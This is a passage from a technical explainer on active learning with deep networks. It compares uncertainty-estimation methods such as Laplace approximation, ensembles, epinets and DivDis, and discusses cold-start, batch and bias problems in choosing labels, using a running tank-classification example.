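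If the features had recorded only brightness, the variance for the American tank in sunshine would be 1/101, again about 0.01, and the model would confidently classify it as Soviet. A Bayesian linear layer measures uncertainty about how to weight its features but treats the features themselves as fixed.

In classification, the distribution over weights has no exact formula, so the learner samples the weights or approximates their distribution. This still takes little compute. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, use Bayesian logistic regression on features from large pretrained models and point out that the large network runs only once per example. Evaluating a hypothetical label then means adding one point to a linear classifier, which makes scores that simulate retraining practical.

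### The Laplace approximation and variational inference

A learner can also estimate its uncertainty from its trained network by measuring how far each weight could move before the fit got noticeably worse. The Laplace approximation does this with the Hessian *H*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at the trained weights. It treats the weights as normally distributed around their trained values with covariance *H*⁻¹. For a single weight, the standard deviation is 0.1 if the curvature is 100 and 1 if the curvature is 1.

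This requires no retraining, but for a network with a million weights the full matrix has a trillion entries. Practitioners often apply the method only to the last layer, or keep only the diagonal of the matrix. The diagonal version ignores correlations between weights, and in the tank example all the relevant doubt is in those correlations. With only the diagonal, each weight gets a variance of 1/101, and the epistemic variance for an American tank in sunshine is 0.02 instead of 2. Mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate normal distribution to each weight during training, gives the same wrong answer here.

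Even with the full matrix, the Laplace approximation describes only weights close to those of one trained network. It gives almost no probability to very different weights that might fit the labels just as well.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Builders normally turn it off for prediction, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, keeps it on. The learner runs the same input through the network perhaps 30 times, with different units missing each time, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. A network that already uses dropout needs no new training, though each prediction takes about 30 times the computation.

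Gal and Ghahramani justified the method as a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Osband, Wen and colleagues note in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) that later papers found the approximation could be very poor. An example with a single weight illustrates one reason. Suppose a fitted weight of 2 multiplies an input of 1, and dropout removes half of all weights at random and doubles the rest to compensate. The output is 0 or 4 with equal probability, whether the weight was fitted to ten examples or ten million. The spread depends on the dropout rate and the size of the weight, whereas epistemic uncertainty should fall as labels accumulate.

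Restricting dropout to the last layer saves computation, because the rest of the network runs only once. In a 2020 comparison by Brosse and colleagues, reported in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, last-layer dropout clearly improved on plain softmax but gave only part of the benefit of full dropout or an ensemble.

### Distance-aware networks

Some designs make a network's uncertainty grow with distance from the training data. SNGP (Liu et al., 2020) constrains the hidden layers so that different inputs stay apart in feature space, and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Without the constraint, a network may map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, and the distance between features could not be used to tell them apart.

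In a simple Gaussian process with one noise-free label, the remaining variance at distance *r* from the labelled point is 1 − exp(−*r*²). It is 0 at the point, 0.63 at a distance of 1 and over 0.99 at a distance of 3. A prediction takes a single pass through the network, but the constraint has to be in place during training, so the method does not work on a network that has already been trained.

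The method assumes that distance from the training set matches relevance, but the two can differ. A picture of a familiar tank in an unusual colour may be far from the training set yet easy to label, while the American tank in sunshine may be close to hundreds of labelled photographs.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several complete networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. It averages their predictions and uses their disagreement as a measure of doubt. *Last Layer Empirical Bayes* (Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) explains that ensembles and Bayesian methods both average a network's outputs over a distribution of weights, and that an ensemble's distribution consists of a few isolated points. These points can lie far apart, so an ensemble can include very different functions that the Laplace approximation would miss.

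Ensembles have generally given the best uncertainty estimates, but an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation as a single network, both to train and to make each prediction. Active learning repeats the training in every round. Osband and colleagues report that practical ensembles often have ten members or fewer because of the computation required.

To find out what is lost by using so few, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran a far more exact method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, on hundreds of specialised processors in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). The method simulates a particle moving over the loss surface and records the weights it visits. A single sample took up to tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The resulting Bayesian networks outperformed deep ensembles, and ensembles came closer to them than mean-field variational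 inference did. But the near-exact networks did surprisingly badly on corrupted data, so a better approximation to the Bayesian answer does not guarantee better behaviour under distribution shift. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found that making each member of an ensemble a Bayesian network improved results on data unlike the training set but worsened them on data like it.

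Agreement between members can also disappear when the input changes slightly. Singh and colleagues add a third applicant, Mary, whose grade average is only 0.01 above Mike's. All ten models accept her, although they split evenly on him. They therefore run every model on small variations of each case and also count any disagreement on those variations. In tests on ensembles of decision trees, abstaining on the cases this method flagged worked about as well as existing methods.

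### Joint predictions over several inputs

All of these methods produce a probability for each input. Even when accurate, these probabilities don't show whether labeling one input would change the prediction for another, and a learner needs this information to choose queries.

Suppose two models receive two unlabelled photographs, the first of an American tank in sunshine and the second of a Soviet tank under cloud. One model assigns each label a 50% probability for every such picture, independently of the others. The other model assigns equal probability to a brightness rule and a shape rule, and assumes that the correct rule gives the right label 90% of the time. The brightness rule labels the first photograph Soviet and the second American, and the shape rule reverses these labels.

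| Labels of the first and second photographs | Coin-toss model | Two-rule model |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet, Soviet | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Soviet, American | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| American, Soviet | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| American, American | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Both models give "Soviet" a probability of 0.5 for each photograph, so no test on single inputs can distinguish them. Suppose the labeller then says that the first tank is American. For the second tank, the coin-toss model still gives "Soviet" a probability of 0.5, but the two-rule model gives it 0.41/0.5, or 0.82, so only the two-rule model represents how much the first label reveals about the second.

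The difference shows up in the joint log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the true combination of labels. It is 2 bits for the coin-toss model and 1.29 bits for the two-rule model. Osband and colleagues prove that a system with a small joint log loss makes decisions close to the best possible, but one with a small log loss on single inputs can still do no better than random guessing in some decision problems. The joint log loss is harder to measure, because with inputs as complicated as photographs a random set may have to be very large to separate the models, so they used a special sampling scheme.

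### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network takes a random number or list of numbers *z* as a second input. Each value of *z* gives a different plausible function, and the joint prediction for several inputs is

*P*(*y*₁, …, *y*_n) = average over *z* of *P*(*y*₁|*x*₁, *z*) × … × *P*(*y*_n|*x*_n, *z*).

The same *z* applies to all the inputs before the averaging, so a label for one input can carry information about another. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) points out that an ordinary ensemble fits this definition if *z* picks one member at random.

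Osband and colleagues' own design, the epinet, gets its variation from a small network attached to a large one. The output is

*f*(*x*, *z*) = base network(*x*) + learnable part(φ(*x*), *z*) + fixed random part(*x*, *z*).

Training never changes the fixed part, which makes the output vary with *z* at every input from the start. Training adjusts the learnable part to cancel this variation on the labelled examples, where every value of *z* has to give a good prediction. It doesn't have to cancel the variation at other inputs, and whatever remains is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that, for a linear model with normally distributed noise, this procedure approaches the exact Bayesian answer as *z* gets longer.

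Osband and colleagues tested the epinet on ImageNet by adding one to a trained image classifier and leaving the classifier's weights unchanged. Accuracy and log loss on single images hardly changed. On joint predictions, the classifier with the epinet beat an ensemble of 100 separately trained networks, although it had fewer parameters than two of those networks. It also beat SNGP and dropout, which they had tuned for the joint score. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) found that the epinet's advantage over ensembles in joint prediction persisted on shifted image data.

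These are large gains for very little extra computation, but the epinet was built to do well on the joint score, and its designers ran the ImageNet tests. They also say that the design and scale of the fixed random part are essential to good performance, and a builder has to choose both before the labels arrive.

### When every member learns the same shortcut

Members of an ensemble can learn the same explanation of the data even if they start from different random weights. Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that fits the labels, so if that feature is brightness, all ten members may learn brightness. BALD would then miss the American tank in sunshine, and adding more members trained in the same way would only make their agreement look more convincing.

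*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives an example from chest X-rays. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung, and so miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

Their method, DivDis, trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled data and differ elsewhere. One network computes shared features, and two or more output layers, called heads, each make a prediction from them. The builder also supplies unlabelled examples from the setting where the system will work. Training minimises

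Σ (label error of each head) + λ₁ Σ (mutual information between each pair of heads) + λ₂ Σ (deviation of each head from the expected share of each label).

The first term uses the labelled data and the other two use the unlabelled data. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because a direct reward for disagreement can be maximised by two heads that depend on the same feature, with one outputting the opposite of the other on every unlabelled example. If the two labels are equally common, heads that always disagree have 1 bit of mutual information, the same as heads that always agree. Mutual information is zero only when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so minimising it pushes the heads towards different features. A head could also bring it to zero by giving every unlabelled example the same label, and the last term prevents this.

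In the second stage, the learner ranks the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree on them, requests labels for the top few, and keeps the head that predicts the most of those labels correctly. For example, if the labelled images show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head might learn to recognise the animal and the other the background. Labelling one image of a cow in a desert would show which head to keep.

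The main experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every training picture in which bird and background did not match, so a classifier could predict every training label from the background alone. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two scored 34.8%. Choosing its better member with queried labels raised this only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognize the bird well enough. DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%. With 4 labels from the target setting, it also outperformed two ways of retraining an ordinary classifier on 128 such labels.

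In another test, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit always predicted the vehicle in the training data. When that link was broken, existing methods labelled the vehicle no better than chance, while DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy and needed only one queried label to find the better head. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, against 86.7% for the best alternative.

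DivDis did much worse on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the standard version of that test, it scored 55.0% on the worst group, with or without group labels for tuning. A rival method, JTT, scored 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% without them. DivDis was therefore less sensitive to tuning, but 55% is only slightly better than chance on a question with two answers.

The method takes about twice as much computation per training step as ordinary training. It also needs unlabelled data that includes examples where the shortcut fails, which is a harder requirement to meet. If the army's pool had no such pictures, the heads could not be both accurate and independent.

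### Whether Bayesian networks update as they should

Information gain also assumes that the model will respond to a new label as its current probabilities imply. An exact Bayesian model always does, because its current prediction equals the average of its possible predictions after the next label, weighted by the probability it assigns to each label. This property is called coherence.

Most approximations to Bayesian inference update inconsistently when data arrive in sequence. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025) tested the Laplace approximation, variational inference and two methods that collect plausible weights during training, SWAG and SGLD. On synthetic regression and real image classification, they found strong evidence that all four have this problem and forget old data as new data arrive. They advise particular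 care in active learning, because every round is an update.

Incoherence can change which query a learner chooses. For example, a model might give a target a 70% chance of being positive and consider both labels equally likely for each of two candidates, A and B. Retraining on A moves the target to 80% if the label is 1 and to 50% if it is 0. The average is 65%, so the model is incoherent by five percentage points. Retraining on B moves the target to 83% or 57%, which average exactly 70%. EPIG has two standard forms that agree for a coherent model. The first subtracts the expected entropy after retraining from the entropy of the current prediction, which gives A 0.02 bits and B 0.06. The second is the mutual information under the model's own updates, which starts from the entropy of the average prediction after retraining and gives A 0.07 bits and B 0.06. The learner therefore chooses B under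 the first form and A under the second.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) compared the entropy and mutual-information forms in eight approximate models, including Laplace approximations, ensembles and dropout, on 1,000 synthetic tasks. The two forms chose different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model, and the entropy form did worse on average for every model. A third form, the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current prediction, differed from mutual information in only 1% to 20% of decisions and is often easier to compute. In a separate test with mean-field linear regression, the entropy form chose worse data than random selection, while the mutual-information form nearly matched exact Bayesian inference.

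They also propose a check that needs no labels. The learner draws hypothetical labels from its own predictions, updates on them, and records the change in its prediction for a target. It repeats this many times. For a coherent model, the changes average to zero. The incoherence ratio is the square of the average change divided by the variance of the changes, which for candidate A is 0.05²/0.15², or about 0.11.

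A low ratio does not mean a model is accurate. An exact Bayesian model that used only brightness would be perfectly coherent and still wrong about the tanks. Conversely, TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, made the most accurate probability predictions on seven of eight datasets, yet its ratio on the classification datasets was at least ten times that of a full Laplace approximation. Reason and colleagues found that the ratio indicates how exposed a model's choices are to change, while how much harm a changed choice does depends on the model's accuracy.

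### When a Bayesian last layer is enough

One way to address these problems is to limit the Bayesian calculation to a part of the network where it is easy to do well. Linear regression on fixed features can be updated exactly, so it is coherent and can't forget old data. Reason and colleagues found that exact methods passed every test of coherence, although refitting a Gaussian process's settings at each update introduced a small inconsistency. Retraining the features in every round removes the guarantee of coherence.

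Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, tested how much doubt a last-layer calculation misses by comparing it with one over all the weights, using a linear approximation of the network around its trained values. In their theory, which covers networks with random weights, the full calculation fits better only when there are far more examples than units in a layer. Their experiments suggest that training removes even that advantage. Across regression, classification and language tasks, the last-layer version consistently matched the full one with much less computation and often rivalled deep ensembles. They conclude that doubt arises from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves.

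*Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026), however, argues that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the uncertainty from earlier layers. It adds information from those layers while using about the same amount of computation. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) makes a similar objection and places the uncertainty on the activations inside a frozen network, which leaves the network's average predictions unchanged.

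For choosing queries, a uniform underestimate does little harm because the ranking stays the same. An underestimate does harm when the features omit the difference that matters, as when they record brightness but not shape. Features learned from a large and varied collection are less likely to have that gap than features learned from the army's 100 photographs, though even narrow training may produce some useful features. On the altered Waterbirds data, Lee and colleagues needed far fewer labels when they refitted only the last layer on a few balanced examples than when they retrained the whole network with them, so the features probably still held some information about the birds.

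A Bayesian linear layer on broad pretrained features is therefore a good first choice for most builders. It needs to be tested on some examples where the suspected shortcuts fail. If such examples are available but unlabeled, DivDis is worth the extra work.

| Method | Cost beyond one trained network | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear layer on fixed features | One linear fit | Has no doubt about differences that the features omit |
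| Laplace approximation | A curvature calculation, too large for all the weights of most networks | Covers only functions close to the trained one; diagonal versions lose correlations |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Many passes per prediction | Spread may not shrink as labels accumulate |
| Distance-aware network | New training with restrained layers, then one pass per prediction | Treats distance as ignorance, even where it has no bearing on the label |
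| Epinet | A small added network | Depends on the design of its fixed random part |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | About twice the computation per training step | Needs unlabelled examples that break the shortcut; weak on CelebA |
| Deep ensemble | Full training and prediction for every member | Members can share a shortcut and agree when they are all wrong |

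## Why query selection works less well with deep networks

A deep network may not learn faster from examples selected for labeling than from random ones, even when its model uncertainty is estimated accurately. The scores described so far suit a learner that starts with a usable model, retrains after every label and keeps the same model to the end. Deep learning projects often start with a handful of labels, collect the rest in large batches and later use them to train a different network.

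### Starting with very few labels

An active learner uses a model to rank the candidates for labeling, and a network trained on ten pictures ranks them badly. Researchers call this the cold-start problem. Zhao, Jiang and Chen (2024), in *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning*, demonstrated it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With fewer than 100 labels, none of the common scores for choosing queries reliably beat random selection.

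When a network has very few labels, better uncertainty estimates would not make querying uncertain examples work well, because ambiguous examples are the wrong ones to label first. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) tested whether better estimates would help in *Active Learning on a Budget*. They trained one network on every label in CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose examples for another network, which started with 10 labels and received 10 more in each round. Querying the examples that this more reliable measure rated as uncertain gave poor results, worse than using the new network's own estimates. They suggest that the new network's poor estimates did less harm because they amounted to choosing almost at random.

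Their theory shows why. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the data is easy to learn and the rest is hard, and that labels from one part teach the learner nothing about the other. After *m*₁ easy labels and *m*₂ hard ones, its error is

*p* × *E*(*m*₁) + (1 − *p*) × *E*(α*m*₂),

where *E* falls as labels accumulate and α measures how much slower the hard part is to learn. In their example, *E*(*m*) = e^(−*m*), *p* is 0.8 and α is 0.1. If the learner has drawn *m* labels at random, another easy label reduces the error at a rate of 0.8e^(−0.8*m*) and another hard one at a rate of 0.02e^(−0.02*m*). When *m* is 1, these rates are 0.36 and 0.02, so the easy label is worth far more. When *m* is 10, they are 0.0003 and 0.016, because the learner has almost mastered the easy part and hardly begun on the hard one. The advantage changes sides at about 4.7 labels.

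Real tasks need far more labels than this toy example, but Hacohen and colleagues observed the same reversal in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Typical examples helped most when there were few labels, and uncertain ones when there were many. The number of labels at which the advantage switches depends on the task, and they leave open how to find it in advance. This is a problem for builders, who have to choose a strategy before buying the labels.

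Their method for small budgets, TypiClust, queries typical examples rather than those the model is uncertain about. It first uses self-supervised learning to train a network on the unlabelled pool, so that similar pictures get similar features. It then groups these features into as many clusters as it will have labels after the next batch. From each of the largest clusters that have no label yet, it queries the most typical example, the one with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. Picking a random member of each cluster worked less well, and so did picking typical examples without clustering, which produced many nearly identical pictures. With roughly one to ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust beat every rival method by a large margin, while the rivals matched random labelling or did worse.

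Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues (2026), in *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?*, report a seemingly conflicting result. They let a network with random, untrained weights choose the first examples. Querying the least confident predictions usually worked better than querying the most confident ones or switching from confident to unconfident partway through. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because an untrained network's confidence has little to do with how typical a picture is, and a learner that takes the most confident predictions without clustering could easily fill its budget with near-copies.

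### Covering the pool

Another repair for small budgets comes with a guarantee. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, analyse a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each example the label of the closest labelled one. Draw a ball of radius δ around each labelled example in feature space. The coverage is the share of the data inside at least one ball. The purity is the share of examples that have no differently labelled example within δ. Then

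error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity).

The bound holds because the classifier can mislabel an example inside a ball only if an example with a different label lies within δ of it. If coverage is 70% and purity is 95%, the error is at most 35%.

Their method, ProbCover, fixes δ and tries to maximise the coverage. The learner repeatedly queries the example whose ball contains the most uncovered examples. Finding the best set is computationally intractable, but this greedy procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. To choose δ without labels, the learner clusters the pool into as many groups as there are classes, treats the groups as labels, and takes the largest radius at which 95% of the balls are pure.

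Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, found that ProbCover's accuracy depended heavily on the radius δ and that the clustering rule often chose it badly. A builder with so few labels can't spare a validation set to tune it. Part of the difficulty is that the ball has a sharp edge, so an example at distance 0.99δ counts as fully covered and one at 1.01δ as not covered at all. Bae and colleagues replaced the ball with a similarity that fades smoothly with distance. On CIFAR-10, varying the width of this function hardly changed the results, and their version outperformed earlier methods on several other small-budget tests.

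All of these methods depend on good features. When Yehuda and colleagues measured distances between raw pixels instead, ProbCover's accuracy fell significantly.

### Choosing labels in batches

Retraining a deep network after every label takes too long, and having people label one example at a time is hard to organise. So the learner usually requests a batch of *B* labels before it trains again. The simplest method is to choose the *B* candidates with the highest scores, but each score is calculated as if that candidate were the only query.

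In the earlier example with four models, candidate B's label was worth 0.92 bits and candidate D's 0.53. Suppose the pool also contains a near-copy of B, for which every model makes the same prediction as for B. A learner that picks the two highest-scoring candidates will choose B and its copy. Their scores add up to 1.84 bits, but the two labels together provide only 0.98, because according to the models' predictions they match about 98% of the time. B and D together provide 1.45 bits.

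BatchBALD, which Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal proposed in *BatchBALD* (2019), scores the batch as a whole:

*H*(*y*₁, …, *y*_B) − average over θ of [*H*(*y*₁|θ) + … + *H*(*y*_B|θ)].

The first term is the joint entropy of all the labels, so a copy adds very little to it. The learner builds the batch greedily, each time adding the candidate that raises the score most. The batches were more varied than BALD's and led to better results. But computing the joint entropy requires summing over every combination of labels, and with ten classes, a batch of 10 has 10 billion. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) offers an approximation that aims for comparable quality with much less computation on large batches.

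Core-set selection chooses queries without using the models' predictions. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that many existing scores were ineffective when queries for image networks were chosen in batches. They proposed choosing the labelled set so that the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest labelled example is as small as possible. This spreads the queries out, since labelling a near-copy of a labelled example does little to reduce that distance.

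Core-set selection also leads the learner to query outliers. Suppose a pool has 100 examples on a line, with 60 at position 0, 39 at position 4 and one at position 20, and the learner can request two labels. ProbCover with a radius of 1 would query one example at 0 and one at 4, which covers 99% of the pool. Core-set selection has to query the outlier, which would otherwise be at least 16 away from any label, so one of the two large groups gets no label. With a third label, it would cover all three positions. Yehuda and colleagues saw this pattern on CIFAR-10. ProbCover did better than core-set selection with 100 labels, but when the learner already had 5,000 labels and added 5,000 more, core-set selection beat random labelling and ProbCover did worst.

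BADGE combines uncertainty with variety, and it needs only one network. Ash and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* (2019). The learner pretends that the network's predicted label ŷ is correct and computes the gradient that this label would produce in the last layer. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020), by Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber, writes out the part of the gradient that belongs to label *i* as

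*g*_i = (*P*(*i*|*x*) − 1[ŷ = *i*]) × *h*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is the list of last-layer features and 1[ŷ = *i*] is 1 for the predicted label and 0 for the others. If there are two labels and the network is 50% sure, the factors in front of *h*(*x*) are −0.5 and 0.5. If it is 99% sure, they are −0.01 and 0.01, so the whole vector is close to zero. The predicted label gives the smallest gradient of any label, which means that the true label must change the network at least this much.

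The learner then draws the batch with k-means++, which picks examples one at a time at random, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest example already in the batch. A near-copy of a chosen example has almost the same vector, so it is very unlikely to be picked. Confident examples all lie near zero, so once one of them is in the batch, the others are unlikely to be picked. The procedure has no settings to tune, which helps because comparing settings would require collecting labels separately for each one.

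The most recent of these repairs is partial batch label sampling, which Hu and Mussmann developed for EPIG, the score that measures information about future predictions. The learner chooses its first query in the usual way. It then draws a provisional label for that query from its own predictions, updates the model as if the label were real, and scores the remaining candidates again. It repeats this until the batch is full, then discards the provisional labels and sends the whole batch to the labeller. Since any one set of provisional labels could be misleading, the learner runs ten simulations in parallel and averages the scores. This method would also fix the example above, because whichever provisional label B receives, the copy is then worth only 0.06 bits on average, while D is still worth 0.53.

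This avoids the explosion of label combinations, but choosing a batch of 20 with ten simulations takes 200 model updates. Hu and Mussmann could run that many because they updated only a linear classifier on fixed features. BatchBALD did not complete one batch of 20 in the time their method took to finish the whole experiment. Across 11 datasets and three budgets, their method was best or statistically tied for best in 88% of comparisons with simpler methods, compared with 39% for BADGE and 29% for core-set selection. With batches of 20, it mostly matched a learner that queried one example at a time. Hu and Mussmann were testing their own method, though, and mostly on tasks with two labels, because the computation grows with the square of the number of classes. Running 200 updates per batch would be impractical for a large network that has to retrain all its layers.

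### Examples that the model cannot learn

A high score can also reflect a limitation of the model that no practical number of labels would remove. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested a wide variety of active learning methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. Across five models and four datasets, the methods failed to beat random labelling. The paper examined the choices of eight methods and found that they tended to choose "collective outliers", groups of examples that the models failed to learn even with labels, such as questions about text in a picture or questions that require outside knowledge.

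The density weighting described earlier can filter out an isolated outlier, but not a large group of similar questions, because the group looks typical. Separating noise from ignorance may not help either. A person could give these questions definite answers, so the learner's uncertainty may be correctly classed as ignorance even when the learner has no way to learn from those answers.

To confirm the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues removed such examples from the pool, and active learning became more efficient as fewer remained. This explains the problem but is harder to use as a fix, because a builder would have to recognise the examples the model can't learn before paying for their labels. As a precaution, a builder can check after each batch whether the model has learned the examples it queried, and stop querying the kinds it hasn't. Which examples can't be learned also depends on the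 model. Current multimodal models can read text in pictures, so some of the outliers of 2021 would now be ordinary training data.

### A biased training set

Unlike randomly chosen examples, actively chosen ones are not a fair sample of the pool, so a model that minimises its average error on them is minimising a biased estimate of its average error on the whole pool. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), Farquhar's doctoral thesis, points out that almost all work on active learning for neural networks ignores this bias.

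Query selection can bias a model by making its labeled examples unrepresentative of the pool. Suppose that 90% of the pool has label 0 and the rest has label 1, and that the model has a single parameter, the number it predicts for every example. The best prediction under squared error is 0.1. If the selection rule favors the rare examples so much that they make up half the labeled set, the model will fit 0.5 instead.

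The standard remedy is to give less weight to examples that the learner was especially likely to choose. Let the pool contain *N* examples, of which the learner labels *M*, and let *q*_m be the probability with which it picked the *m*th one from those that remained. The correction in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), by Farquhar and colleagues, multiplies the loss on that example by

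*v*_m = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*_m) − 1].

Under random labelling, *q*_m is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and every weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 and a budget of 100, the first example picked gets a weight of 0.19 if the learner was ten times as likely as random labelling to pick it, and 9.1 if it was a tenth as likely. The formula requires the learner to sample its queries, giving every unlabelled example some chance of being picked. A learner that always takes the top-scoring example gives all the others a probability of zero, and no weighting can make up for examples that could never enter the sample.

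Reweighting restores the answer of 0.1 for the model with one parameter, but it often changes very little for a deep network. A network that can tell the two kinds of example apart will predict 0 for one and 1 for the other, so its loss is zero on every labelled example. Multiplying these zeros by different weights does not change the solution.

Farquhar and colleagues found that the bias from selecting queries harmed linear regression but could help neural networks, even though correcting it nearly always gave a better estimate of the error. A flexible network fits its training examples too closely, so its training loss is lower than its real error. Selecting hard examples raises the training loss, so the two biases can partly cancel. For most builders, the correction is therefore more useful for measuring a network's error than for training it. Zhao and colleagues use it to estimate how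 much each candidate would reduce the error.

### Labels chosen for a different model

Labeled data usually stays in use longer than the model used to select it. A team may later switch to a better network, or may have chosen the queries with a small network because ranking the whole pool with a large one was too slow. In both cases, data selected using one model is used to train another, called the successor.

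Lowell, Lipton and Wallace tested the consequences in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018). They let each of several models select a training set, then also trained every other model, called a successor, on that set. They compared how each successor performed with its own choices, another model's choices and a random sample, averaging the results over ten runs. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) reports their finding that a successor can do worse with another model's choices than with the same number of labels acquired without active learning. It adds that this raises doubts about whether active learning is practical, since people commonly train different models on the same labelled data.

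The tank parable suggests how this can happen. A model that sorts tanks by brightness is least sure about pictures of medium brightness, so it will query those. A successor that recognises shapes gains no particular benefit from those pictures, and would probably learn more from a random sample with a wider range of tanks and angles.

No fix removes this problem completely. Methods such as TypiClust and ProbCover choose examples by their position in feature space rather than by one classifier's uncertainty, so the examples they choose should transfer better, at least to models with similar features. Hu and Mussmann cite earlier work in which a linear model on fixed pretrained features worked well as a stand-in for selecting data. A builder who expects to change models can also spend part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen examples, which are not tailored to any model.

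### When unlabelled data does most of the work

A network trained from scratch has to learn its features from the labels. Pretraining now supplies those features, and semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together, can spread a few labels across a whole pool. With either method, carefully choosing which examples to label helps less. Hacohen and colleagues cite two 2021 studies that found active learning added little once semi-supervised training was in use.

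Their own results suggest that this conclusion was too broad. Semi-supervised training helps most when labels are scarce, which is also when uncertainty scores work worst. They trained FlexMatch, a semi-supervised method, with 10 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10. The usual active learning scores did no better than random labelling, but TypiClust's choices brought accuracy to 93.2%, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection.

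Missing classes explain some of this gap. Ten random pictures from ten equally common classes leave about 3.5 classes without a label on average, and the chance that they include every class is about 1 in 2,800. If a class has no label, the model can't predict it, however well it has grouped the pictures. TypiClust usually finds a more balanced set because its clusters roughly follow the classes. But TypiClust also beat a random sample with equal numbers from each class, so balance is only part of the explanation.

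Semi-supervised training also makes a bad query more harmful. *A Survey on Deep Active Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these methods are highly sensitive to outliers and wrong labels. The model assigns labels to unlabelled examples and trains on them, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes.

### Pretrained models and ambiguous tasks

Pretraining can also make active learning more useful. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues studied the problem that Taylor and colleagues call inductive ambiguity identification in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (2022). Their example is a set of red squares and blue circles, where the label of a blue square would show whether the task is to sort by colour or by shape.

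They used the simplest score, least confidence, with ordinary pretrained networks. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, 95% of the training pictures show a bird against the matching background. In another, Treeperson, the task is to tell whether a photograph contains a person, and the training photographs of people usually also contain a building. The other two use animal photographs from automatic cameras in new locations and product reviews by new reviewers.

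| Dataset | Gain in accuracy over random labelling (percentage points) | Labels needed by random labelling for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 | 5 times as many |
| Wildlife cameras | 9 | 1.8 times as many |
| Treeperson | 2 | 1.6 times as many |
| Amazon reviews | 1 | 1.3 times as many |

Tamkin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the three image datasets with the same kinds of network without pretraining. Active learning then either gave no benefit or reduced performance. The pretrained networks had queried mismatched pictures, such as land birds on water, far more often than those pictures occurred in the data.

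They think pretraining helps because it gives the network separate features for the bird and the background. A linear classifier could distinguish the four combinations of bird and background much more easily from pretrained features than from untrained ones. In the tank example, suppose the score for "Soviet" minus the score for "American" is 1.5 × brightness + 1.5 × shape, with each feature equal to 1 or −1. For a Soviet tank in sunshine, the difference is 3, and the network is 95% confident. For an American tank in sunshine, the features cancel, the confidence falls to 50%, and the picture goes to the top of the queue. A single network's confidence can reveal an ambiguity, but only if the network already gives some weight to both explanations.

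The large gain on Waterbirds is also partly due to the design of the test. Mismatched pictures made up 5% of the training data but half of the test data, so a random sample from the pool prepared the model poorly for the test. When Tamkin and colleagues raised the share of matched pictures in the training data from 50% to 95%, the advantage of active learning grew steadily. The gain should be smaller when the training data already resemble the cases the system will be used on.

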